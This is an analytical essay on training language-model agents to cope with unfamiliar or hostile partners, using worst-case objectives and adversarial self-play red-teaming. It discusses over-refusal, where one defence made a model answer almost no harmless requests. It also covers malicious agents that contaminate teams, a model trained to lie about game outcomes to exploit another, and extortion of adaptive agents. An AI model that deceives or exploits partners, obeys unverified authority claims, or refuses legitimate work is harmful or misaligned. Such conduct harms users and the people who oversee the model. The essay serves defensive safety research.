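Suppose a developer is choosing between two policies. The trusting policy does whatever its partner asks, and earns 1 with an honest partner and −5 with an attacker. The guarded policy checks each request first. The checks take time, so it earns only 0.8 with an honest partner, but it earns the same with an attacker.

If a share p of partners are attackers, the trusting policy's average score is:

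(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

The trusting and guarded policies both average 0.8 when p, the fraction of partners that attack, is 1/30. Training for the best average therefore produces the trusting policy when attackers are rarer than that. At 1% attackers, for example, the trusting policy scores 0.94 and the guarded policy scores 0.8.

Minimax training ignores how common each partner is and maximises the score with the worst one. The trusting policy's worst score is −5 and the guarded policy's is 0.8, so the guarded policy scores higher on this measure even if only one partner in a million attacks. The developer doesn't need to know p, but the method can favour very cautious policies. A policy that refuses every request and earns 0 with everyone would also beat the trusting policy.

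A risk-averse objective lies between the two. It replaces the average of the scores u with:

−(1/τ) × log E[ exp(−τu) ]

E is the average over partners, and τ sets the degree of risk aversion. The exponential makes bad scores count for much more than good ones. With 1% attackers and τ = 1, the trusting policy scores:

−log( 0.99 × e⁻¹ + 0.01 × e⁵ ) = −log(0.364 + 1.484) ≈ −0.61

The guarded policy always earns 0.8, so its risk-averse score is also 0.8, and it ranks first. Qu and colleagues use this formula for uncertainty about what a partner will do. Applying it here to types of partner is only an illustration.

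| Objective | Trusting | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 1% attackers | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Average, 5% attackers | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Risk-averse, τ = 1, 1% attackers | −0.61 | 0.80 |
| Worst case | −5.00 | 0.80 |

Changing τ moves the point at which the guarded policy starts to win:

| τ | Guarded policy wins if attackers exceed |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (plain average) | 1 in 30 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 41 |
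| 0.5 | 1 in 181 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 3 | 1 in 80 million |

Average training can favour the guarded policy if the developer penalises harm heavily enough. If the penalty for an attack were 50 points instead of 5, the plain average would favour that policy as soon as attackers exceeded 1 in 255. But the developer would still have to guess how common attackers will be, and attackers can respond by sending more of the requests that work. Risk aversion also requires judgment, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling τ.

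The risk-averse objective also fails if attackers never appear in training, because with p = 0 the trusting policy scores 1 at every τ. Minimax training fails in the same case, since it protects only against the partners that the developer included.

### Searching for the worst mix of partners

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, turn the worst case into a training method. The usual approach draws partners from a pool with equal probability. Theirs adjusts the probabilities, written β, while the agent learns:

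max over π of min over β of Σ β(σ) × U(π, σ)

Here σ is a scenario, which combines copies of the agent with partners from the pool, and U is the average score of the agent's copies. Training repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the agent's score in each scenario.
2. Raise the probability of scenarios where the agent scores badly and lower the others.
3. Update the agent to score better under the new probabilities.

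The solution does at least as well on any mix of the training scenarios as on its own worst mix. But the method can fail to separate policies if they all do equally badly with one partner. If the pool in the worked example also contained a partner that makes every policy score −5, the trusting and guarded policies would have the same worst score, and minimax training couldn't choose between them.

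Regret avoids this problem. A policy's regret with a partner is the best score any policy could get with that partner, minus the policy's own score. Every policy has zero regret with the hopeless partner, so that partner no longer affects the choice. If the trusting and guarded policies are the only ones available, the trusting policy has a regret of 5.8 with the attacker and the guarded policy has a regret of 0.2 with an honest partner. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects the guarded policy. But the trainer first has to find the best response to every partner, which takes a lot of computation.

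Villin and colleagues tested both versions on three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The agents trained with nine hand-written partners, such as one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The test used 512 new partners that behaved much like the training ones.

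| Training method | Average score | Score with worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal mix of partners | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

Training on the worst-case score gave the best average score and the best score with the worst partner, but also a very large regret. The search for the worst mix of partners settled on the one that always defects, so the agent never practiced with cooperative partners. It learned to defect almost always and did not learn how to respond to cooperation. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could have the same worst-case score and do better elsewhere. A language model with the equivalent failure would treat every colleague as an attacker and refuse legitimate work.

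They also trained agents in two Overcooked kitchens. The training and test partners came from the same procedure with different random seeds. A second test used partners from Melting Pot, a public suite of multi-agent games.

| Training method | New partners, average | New partners, worst | Melting Pot, average | Melting Pot, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
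| Worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| Equal mix of partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Own past versions | 152.2 | 16.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |

Worst-case training again had the best averages. It even beat the equal mix on the training partners, 266.9 to 209.7, although that average weights them equally. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing probabilities worked like a curriculum and sped up learning. If so, part of the gain comes from more efficient training and might shrink with longer runs.

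However, the agent's score with its worst training partner was 225.3, and its score with the worst new partner was 66.0. So even a new seed of the same procedure produced partners that the worst-case search had not prepared it for. Villin and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of loss. If every new partner's action probabilities are within a distance ε of some training partner's, the worst score falls by less than:

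ε × T² × (largest reward per step) / 2

T is the number of steps. In their Prisoner's Dilemma test, ε is 0.5, T is 3 and the largest reward is 5, so the limit is 11.25 points. The agent's worst training score was 3 and scores can't go below 0, so the guarantee rules out nothing in that test. It is weaker still for long conversations, because the possible loss grows with the square of T.

These experiments also contain no determined attackers. The method assumes that partners partly share the agent's goal, and Villin and colleagues chose preferences that kept the cooking partners cooperative. Even the most selfish partner loses only a little when the other cook scores, which makes it closer to a rival than a saboteur.

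### Risk aversion about a partner's behaviour

The risk-averse formula can also be written as a contest with an imaginary adversary:

min over q of [ E_q(u) + (1/τ) × KL(q, x) ]

Here x is the partner's expected behaviour and q is the behaviour the adversary chooses instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q, x) = Σ q log(q/x) measures how far q departs from x. The adversary tries to lower the score but is penalised for departing from x, and a larger τ reduces the penalty. In the worked example with 1% attackers and τ = 1, the adversary raises the share of attackers to about 80%. The trusting policy's average score falls to −3.82, and adding the penalty of 3.20 gives −0.61 again.

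Qu and colleagues use this idea mainly to stop agents from free-riding, which means leaving the work to their partner. In one example, two players each get a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces a player's reward by 0.4. A player who works always gets 0.6. Free-riding is riskier because it gives 1 if the partner works and 0 otherwise. Qu and colleagues prove that enough risk aversion removes free-riding in two-player games of this kind.

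More caution can even raise scores. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalized for its own effort. Without risk aversion, each pushes one third of the way, because it relies on the other's effort but ignores how its own effort helps the other. Both would do best if each pushed 0.4 of the way. Some risk aversion moves them towards 0.4, but too much moves them past it. Both results assume that the players share the main reward, so they don't show that caution helps with a hostile partner.

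To use the idea in training, Qu and colleagues give each agent a learned adversary that stands in for its partner. Their algorithm, SRPO, works as follows:

1. The agent plays with its adversary instead of its real partner.
2. The adversary learns to lower the agent's score, but pays a penalty for acting differently from the real partner.
3. The agent learns to raise its score with ordinary reinforcement learning.

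In a simplified Overcooked game, agents trained with independent PPO always free-rode, and pairs of free-riders from different runs did badly together. SRPO agents shared the work and scored higher, even with partners from other runs. In a game where two agents chase a third, SRPO scored slightly lower in training, but its performance dropped much less with new partners.

They also tried SRPO on small language models solving school mathematics problems. Two models answer a problem separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own twice. The problem counts as solved only if both final answers are right. The pairs below combine Qwen models of different sizes (in billions of parameters) that had trained with the same method.

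| Pair of models | Independent PPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 0.6B | 0.605 | 0.622 |
| 0.5B and 3B | 0.651 | 0.686 |
| 0.5B and 4B | 0.846 | 0.873 |
| 0.6B and 3B | 0.573 | 0.616 |
| 0.6B and 4B | 0.711 | 0.848 |
| 3B and 4B | 0.709 | 0.732 |

The paper reports gains of up to 19.27%, the relative increase from 0.711 to 0.848. The other five gains are between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. It is hard to know how much a small gain means because the results don't follow model size. The 4B model did better with the 0.5B model than with the 3B one.

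A second test paired each Qwen model with a small Llama model, which came from an unseen model family and had received no extra training. The Qwen models' own accuracy rose by 1.6 to 8.4 points. The Llama model was unreliable, but it was not instructed to mislead its partner. Both tests also measured accuracy, not safety.

The penalty also limits how well SRPO prepares an agent for attackers. The adversary is penalized heavily for sending a message that an honest partner would almost never write, so the agent hardly ever practises with such messages. SRPO is therefore better suited to careless partners than to hostile ones who send them.

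### Damage from one malicious team member

In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm one bad agent can do in a team of three language models. In one test, NetSafe, they rewrote a randomly chosen agent's profile to give it malicious traits. They counted an attack as successful if the team's final output was harmful, and also recorded a contagion rate, the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point.

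The teams had three layouts. In a chain, each agent sees only the previous agent's message. In a tree, two agents talk and a third summarises. In a complete network, every agent reads all the messages. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the contagion rate.

| Team | Chain | Tree | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.9% / 36.1% | 27.7% / 41.3% | 42.6% / 54.7% |
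| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.8% / 40.4% | 16.8% / 27.0% | 33.7% / 43.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AdvEvo-MARL | 6.9% / 35.6% | 2.0% / 35.0% | 0.3% / 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvEvo-MARL | 1.0% / 19.1% | 6.9% / 24.4% | 0% / 2.6% |

The complete network was the most dangerous layout for both ordinary Qwen models. *Train Locally, Learn Together* had found a similar amount of damage when an unaligned copy took over the main role in a chain.

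The contagion rates suggest that this test provides less evidence about partners than it seems to. If the malicious agent always misbehaved, the rate would be at least one in three, so a rate of 35% fits a team in which the malicious agent misbehaves and the others mostly don't. But GPT-4o-mini's rates were almost zero, so the agent with the malicious profile must usually have behaved safely. The same appears to be true of the AdvEvo-MARL teams in the complete network. Their low attack success rates could therefore mean that a safety-trained model won't play the attacker, rather than that it can resist one. Using an unaligned model from another family as the malicious agent would be a clearer test.

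### Attackers that learn during training

AdvEvo-MARL trains defenders together with attackers that keep changing. Two other methods do the same for single models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) introduces AdvGame. For unseen partners, the important questions are where the training attackers come from, whether old ones stay in use, and how much the test attackers differ from those used in training.

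| Method | Training attackers | Past attackers | Attackers at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Current copy of the defender | No pool described | Attack methods not used in training, one of them planned by GPT-4o |
| AdvGame | Separate model, usually from the same family | Blended into a running average | Standard safety tests and stronger adaptive attacks |
| AdvEvo-MARL | Separate Qwen2.5 models | No pool described | Three kinds of attack on teams of Qwen2.5 models |

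WaltzRL, described earlier, also trains two models together, but its second model is a helper and not an attacker.

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its intent. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker wins points when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so a defender that refuses everything loses points on harmless requests.

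Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing its policy alone, the defender answers every request safely. The proof is short:

1. A defender that always refuses scores 0, so the equilibrium defender scores at least 0 against the equilibrium attacker.
2. The attacker can't lower that score by switching to any other request, so the defender scores at least 0 on every request.
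3. The judge gives harmful answers a negative score, so no answer is harmful.

This would also cover requests from unfamiliar partners, since the proof applies to any request from any sender. But the proof assumes that training reaches an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say is hard in practice, and that the judge is always right. It also assumes that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, whereas the actual training adds rewards for format and for keeping the original intent. The game has only one request and one answer, so the proof doesn't cover a partner that builds up to something harmful over many messages.

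Self-RedTeam shows the same weakness in tests with three attack methods it had not trained on. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

| Model | Multi-turn conversation | Repeated rewriting | Automated optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

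Training lowered every attack success rate, but the multi-turn attack still succeeded at least 62% of the time. GPT-4o planned that attack and a larger Qwen model carried it out, so the attacker came from outside the training process and partly from another model family. The test can't separate the effect of the new family from that of having several turns.

Practising against a changing attacker reduced harmful answers on one of two sets of disguised harmful requests. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a version that trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. On the first set of requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 37.2% after Self-RedTeam and 50.5% after defender-only training. On the second, the rates were about equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%. The model complied with 96.9% of disguised harmless requests after Self-RedTeam and 98.8% after defender-only training.

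Tests should also measure over-refusal, as the comparison with another safeguarding method, LLM-LAT, shows. LLM-LAT nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The resulting model behaves much like the policy in the worked example that refuses everyone.

Self-play also produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker with the fixed opponent used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Still, the effective number of tactics in self-play was only 4.6 of the 35 listed, and a model that trains against itself can practise only on the attacks it generates.

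**AdvGame.** Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and the defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that shared parameters may push the attacker towards refusing to attack. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so they used a version with its refusals removed.

AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The defender therefore practises on these mistakes, which matter most with an unfamiliar partner. AdvGame does not reward the attacker every time the defender loses, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer.

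AdvGame keeps some trace of past attackers. The attacker that writes the training requests is a running average of the attacker's parameters over time:

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current attacker

If γ were 0.1, the attacker from ten updates earlier would have a weight of about 0.035. Paulus and colleagues report that generating data this way makes training much more stable. But averaging the parameters of two attackers produces one new attacker, so the defender doesn't get to practise against both, and averaging can't replace a pool of attackers.

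Their analysis also gives a reason to hope that defences carry over to attackers the defender never trained against. In an idealised model that stores a separate answer for every request, the best answer doesn't depend on which attacker sent the request or how often. But a real model uses the same parameters for all requests, so the requests it trains on affect how it answers new ones. Paulus and colleagues report that their defender resists strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models, and that they can use the trained attacker to probe models it never trained with. A developer could therefore use attackers from other laboratories' training runs as held-out partners.

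**AdvEvo-MARL.** Pan and colleagues first teach the attackers known techniques using about 4,000 examples, then train attackers and defenders together. The defenders earn rewards for safe answers and for solving mathematics problems. Besides the malicious-profile test, the evaluation included attacks hidden in messages between agents or in the user's instructions.

The AdvEvo-MARL abstract reports that attack success stayed below 20%, compared with up to 38.33% for the baselines. The highest rate for an AdvEvo-MARL team was 17.68%, in a complete network with a manipulated user instruction. The baseline maximum in the abstract is too low, since the ordinary Qwen2.5-3B team reached 42.57%. The paper also claims that contagion stayed below 35%, but its results include a rate of 50.42% for a trained team. In that case, the final output was harmful only 6.73% of the time, so agents often behaved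 unsafely along the way even when the team's answer was fine. This matters if the agents can act on their own, because one may send an email or delete a file before the team produces its final answer.

Pan and colleagues also found that training defenders against changing attackers instead of a fixed set of attacks lowered attack success by 12% on the malicious-profile test, but only slightly on the other two. Training the defenders as a team instead of one at a time also brought a 12% gain on the malicious-profile test. Pan and colleagues attribute this gain to defences that agents learn only together. If so, these defences might depend on teammates from the same training run. Testing the team with a defender from another run would show whether they do.

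### Keeping a pool of old attackers

Training only against the latest attacker can make a defender lose its defences against earlier ones. Suppose there are two types of attack, A and B. A defender that specialises in one type scores 1 against that type and −5 against the other, and a broad defender scores 0.8 against both. If the attacker uses A, the defender learns to specialise in A. The attacker then switches to B, the defender specialises in B, and the attacker switches back. Training never produces the broad defender, because a specialist in the current attack always scores higher.

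Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a general method that avoids such cycles by keeping every attacker and defender:

1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Test every attacker with every defender and record the scores in a table.
3. Find an equilibrium of the table, meaning a mix of attackers and a mix of defenders from which neither side gains by switching.
4. Train a new defender as the best response to the mix of attackers, and a new attacker as the best response to the mix of defenders.
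5. Add both to the pools and repeat until the new agents bring no improvement.

An "oracle" here is the training run that finds a best response. In the example, the pools soon contain both types of attack and both specialists. The equilibrium mix of attacks is half A and half B. A specialist averages −2 against that mix and the broad defender earns 0.8, so the next training run produces the broad defender. Neither attack can lower that defender's score, so the process stops.

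The Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS) applies this kind of game analysis to language models. It trains a population of attacking models in multi-turn conversations with a defending model, searches for an equilibrium between the two sides, and uses a measure of how much the attacks differ in meaning to keep the population varied. Like fictitious co-play, it prepares one side by exposing it to many partners. The differences are in where the partners come from and how often each appears:

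| | Fictitious co-play | PSRO and similar methods |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's goal | Same as the learner's | To make the learner fail |
| When the pool forms | Before the learner trains | During training, in response to the learner |
| How often each partner appears | Equally often | According to the equilibrium |

A trainer could copy fictitious co-play more directly by training many attackers against an old version of the model and then freezing them. This would take less compute, but the attackers would all target the old model's weaknesses and would not adapt to new ones in the model that replaces it. Adding a few new attackers at each stage of training would fix this without a full equilibrium search.

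Filling the table of scores is the most compute-intensive part of PSRO. Ten attackers and ten defenders make 100 pairs, so filling the table once at 200 conversations per pair takes 20,000 conversations. Each further round adds a row and a column.

Keeping old partners doesn't guarantee variety. In Villin and colleagues' cooking test, agents that trained with their own past versions scored 16.7 with their worst new partner, compared with 66.0 for worst-case training. A pool of attackers that all started from one language model might have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues cite one project that uses a population to train against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A more informative test would start the attackers from several model families and keep one family out of training. If attacks from that family succeed much more often than attacks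 from new attackers in the training families, the defender has learned to resist attacks typical of particular models rather than attacks in general.

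## Adapting to a partner and keeping a rule

Training with varied partners can teach an agent to adapt its behaviour to each one, or to keep some behaviour the same with all of them. Adapting is mostly better for coordination. For example, the two chefs in the narrow passage earn more reward when one matches the other's side than when one always steps right. Much of safety requires consistent behaviour instead, because a request to leak customer records is equally unacceptable from a polite partner and a rude one.

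Write x for the facts that should settle a decision, such as what the partner wants, what the user has authorised and what proof of authority exists. Write ρ for the partner. A decision is invariant if, for every pair of partners ρ and ρ′:

P(act | x, ρ) = P(act | x, ρ′)

Most jobs need both abilities. An agent should adapt how it divides the work with its partner but not change what it is willing to do. This is hard when the partner talks about authority, because the agent has to decide whether that talk belongs in x or is only a feature of ρ.

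### Three partners and three simple policies

Suppose a coding agent has permission to change the code of a payment service but not to touch its customer database. It may meet any of these partners:

- A partner that prefers another division of labour. The agent planned to write the fix and leave the tests to its partner, but the partner wants to write the fix.
- A partner that asks the agent to delete old customer records so that the tests run faster. Nobody has authorised this.
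- A partner that asks for the same deletion and truthfully reports that its user, who is responsible for the database, has authorised it.

| Policy | Other division of labour | Unauthorised deletion | Authorised deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the partner | Work goes well | Records lost | Work goes well |
| Always refuse | Work stalls | Records safe | Legitimate work blocked |
| Judge the request, whoever sends it | Work goes well | Records safe | Depends on the evidence |

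Following a partner's requests may be close to an agent's default behavior. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority to give instructions, so an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as approved.

Judging the request is the best of the three policies, but it can't settle the last column alone. A partner with no authorisation can send exactly the same sentence as the truthful one. Bayes' rule shows how much the sentence is worth:

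odds of approval after the message = odds before × P(message | approved) / P(message | not approved)

If dishonest partners copy the wording of honest ones and send it just as often, the last fraction is 1 and the message gives no evidence about whether a partner is honest.

The agent can still check, as the guarded policy does. If the deletion earns 1 point when the user approved it and loses 50 when not, and asking the database's owner deducts 0.1, checking scores higher on average than trusting the report when more than 1 report in 500 is false. This assumes that the owner is available and answers correctly.

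### Evidence that has to come from outside the message

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested how models react to claims that actions such as paying an expense had been approved. Each task had two versions that looked identical to the model, one in which the claim was true and one in which it was false. The test therefore measures how much a model relies on the claim.

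In one experiment, authenticated signs that the sender held delegated authority made Claude Sonnet 5 choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false, and Nemotron 3 Super 33 to 38 points more often. Both models also acted more often on true claims, by about the same amount, so the signs made them more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

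This effect was not general. In another experiment with different tasks, a verified identity did not change how often Claude (0%) or Llama 4 Maverick (98.3%) acted on false claims. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to 0%, but it also acted on true claims 57 percentage points less often. A developer who looked only at false claims would mistake this broader drop for better judgement.

A check at the tool worked better than the models' own caution. When the proof of approval was invalid, Nemotron and Llama still requested the action in just over half of trials. The tool blocked every one of these requests because it was a fixed program that verified signatures. A valid signature shows who vouched for a claim but not that the claim is true, so a false claim signed by a compromised signer could pass. If two of three independent people must sign, an attacker has to compromise two of them.

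The proof must also remain reliable when agents pass it on. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) distinguishes between which agent sent a request and where its authority came from. The paper's prototype checked the two separately and rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. The remaining test succeeded because nothing checked whether the meaning of the permission stayed within its original limits as agents delegated it. An intermediary that held the shared key could also change the permission and produce valid evidence for the new version. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets the goal that each step of delegation "can only narrow authority". In the payment example, a partner whose user may read the database should never be able to pass on a right to delete from it.

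Training can't supply any of this infrastructure, but it can teach an agent to look for proof, ask for it when it's missing, and proceed with the work once it arrives.

### Does a varied pool teach an agent to keep a rule?

The case for using partner diversity to teach invariance runs as follows:

1. The training partners differ in ways that have no bearing on whether a request is acceptable, such as name, tone and model family.
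2. Every kind of partner sends both acceptable and unacceptable requests.
3. The reward for each decision depends on the request and the evidence, not on the sender.
4. An agent that relies on an irrelevant feature therefore loses reward with some partners, and training weakens the habit.
5. Future partners will differ from the training partners in similar ways.
6. So the agent will keep making the same decisions with partners it has never met.

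Even with varied partners, a trainer may not have every kind of partner send both harmful and legitimate requests. Commercial models often refuse to write harmful requests, so the trainer may get those from a model with its refusals removed and the legitimate ones from all the other partners. The agent can then do well in training by recognising one model's writing style, but this shortcut fails when a commercial model passes on a harmful request.

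Step 4 describes only a tendency. With 36 partners, a network could learn one rule for all of them or 36 separate rules that happen to agree. Both would earn full reward in training, so only tests with held-out partners can distinguish them. Step 5 is weakest when the partner is an attacker, because attackers search for the kind of difference that the training pool lacked.

Which simple policy scores best depends mostly on the reward. The table shows each policy's average score under three possible rewards, with the same partners and assuming half the requests in the pool are acceptable.

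| The trainer gives 1 point when | Always follow | Always refuse | Judge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner gets what it asked for | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing harmful happens | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The decision fits the request | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first reward trains deference. The second doesn't distinguish good judgement from blanket refusal, which is simpler to learn. Only the last selects the policy a developer wants, and it needs a grader with information about which requests are actually authorised.

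Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence in language models. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins over several rounds. In each round, every coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and the players have to exchange messages to find out which is which. Together they earn most if they tell the truth and let the player who values the coins more take them all. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in three ways, with these average points per round:

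| Training signal | With itself | With a greedy agent | Greedy agent's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on own points produced the greedy agents. Training on the sum produced generous agents that greedy ones exploited. Advantage Alignment adds a term to the agent's own training signal:

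signal = A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k

A₁(t) measures how much better than usual the agent's move at round t turned out for the agent, and A₂(t) measures the same for the other player. The discount γ makes older rounds count less, and β sets the strength of the term. If recent rounds went badly for the agent, the sum is negative and training favours moves that hurt the other player, while if they went well, training favours moves that help the other player. The agents learned to cooperate with cooperators and withhold cooperation from greedy players.

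The three rows don't isolate the effect of the training signal, because only the Advantage Alignment agents also practised with past versions of themselves. In a separate test that does isolate it, Piche and colleagues kept the past versions but removed the extra term. All three runs turned greedy, in this game and in two others, so practising with past versions was not enough to prevent greedy play. Advantage Alignment was also unstable, since 2 of its 8 runs ended greedy and an attempt with another model family broke down.

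Permissions also shouldn't depend on reciprocity. These agents scored 44.9 against generous partners, who scored 37.1, so they adapted by exploiting their partners' generosity. An agent that trusted partners in return for good treatment could itself be exploited, since a partner could behave well for nine rounds and ask for the deletion in the tenth.

### The price of adapting

An experiment at Google most clearly explains why an agent that adapts can be exploited. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1.

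The agents spent half of their games with other learning agents and half with opponents that followed fixed random rules. Each rule consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. No agent was told which kind of opponent it faced. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, or revealed who the opponent was, the agents learned to defect.

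VentureBeat described the trained agent as a large language model, but it was a small recurrent network with 128 hidden units. It is therefore evidence about a mechanism and not yet about language models. Weis and colleagues explain that mechanism in steps:

1. Varied opponents teach the agent to work out an opponent's habits during a game and play the best response.
2. An agent that responds this way is open to extortion, because an opponent can choose habits that make giving in the best response.
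3. When two agents both try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

To test the extortion step directly, researchers froze an adapting agent and trained a new agent only against it. The new agent learned to take an unfair share.

In a made-up example, the extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates, and never after its opponent defects. The opponent gives up 1 point by cooperating but gains an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points in the next round, so a well-adapted opponent keeps cooperating. It averages 0.2 points per round while the extorter averages 1.4, more than the 1 point of mutual cooperation. In the experiment, the new agent reached about 1.25 with one training algorithm and 0.9 with the other.

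A deployed language model is much like the frozen agent. Its parameters stay fixed, it adapts within a conversation, and anyone with access can train another model against it. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at low reasoning effort, in Trust-and-Split. The Qwen model learned to misstate which hand had won at rock-paper-scissors and claim the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false account even when both hands were known. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. So an agent can respond to its partner without being easy to exploit, but training with varied opponents doesn't guarantee this.

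Alexander Meulemans, one of the Google researchers, told VentureBeat that developers should train with mixed pools and that standard algorithms such as GRPO can reproduce the effect. Piche and colleagues trained agents with a version of GRPO, and the agents became greedy, which is a reason for caution. But those agents trained only by self-play, without the random fixed opponents that Weis and colleagues used.

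A developer can limit the damage by choosing what the agent may adapt. A partner that exploits flexibility over the division of labour gets the agent to do more than its share of the work, which is a bounded loss, whereas a partner that exploits flexibility over the database could cause the loss of every record in it.

### Compromise dilutes experts and saboteurs

Language models in a team also adapt to one another by compromising. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four models discuss a task for four rounds and then vote. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and only one member had the expert information. The score was the total distance from the expert ranking, so lower is better. The expert alone scored 14.8 and the team scored 25.4, even though every member had been told who the expert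 was. Teams of four experts scored 16.2, so discussion itself did little harm. The more often the other members proposed a position between the expert's and their own, the further the team fell behind the expert (r = 0.55).

The paper's headline figure is for teams that did not know who the expert was. On five exam benchmarks, they fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal group that always picks a member with the right answer. Teams that did know fell about 4% to 24% short, and beat their best single member on four of the five benchmarks. The evidence that consensus holds experts back is therefore stronger in the ranking tasks.

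Pappu and colleagues then gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. Results barely worsened in the two ranking tasks they tried. They hypothesize that compromise dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. If three members place an item 5th and the fourth places it 15th, the average position is 7.5 whether the fourth member is an expert or a saboteur.

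That protection doesn't carry over easily to permissions. A team can rank an item 7th as a compromise, but it has no similar middle option when deciding whether to delete a customer's records, and one agent with access to the database can act before anyone votes. Compromise also favors the view with the most supporters, so it would work against the team if several members were hostile or had read the same false message. An automated search for better instructions brought the Moon teams much closer to the expert, mainly through instructions to copy the expert exactly. With such instructions, an attacker could mislead the team just by being mistaken for the expert.

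### Fixed rules and over-refusal

An agent that keeps a rule with every partner may also apply it in situations the rule's author never imagined, and so refuse legitimate work. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, makes a general form of this objection and states that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules in most cases because rules often fail to cover unforeseen situations. It also worries that a narrow trained behaviour can spread, so that a model taught to follow one cautious rule comes to care more about covering itself than about helping.

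A rule can fix the condition for acting and let the answer depend on whether a partner meets it. The rule "Refuse deletions that another agent requests" blocks a truthful partner, while "Delete records only with proof of approval from the person responsible" lets the same partner through once the proof arrives. Anthropic sees a case for firm rules where errors are severe or where flexibility would invite manipulation, and both are true of deleting customer records.

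Its guidance on other agents is similar. Claude should treat instructions from agents it doesn't act for as information, not commands. When one instance of Claude directs others, it counts as their operator or user, so they may follow its instructions, but the text they send back counts only as input. Claude should therefore treat the same sentence from the same model differently depending on the sender's role, so invariance should hold only between senders with equal authority.

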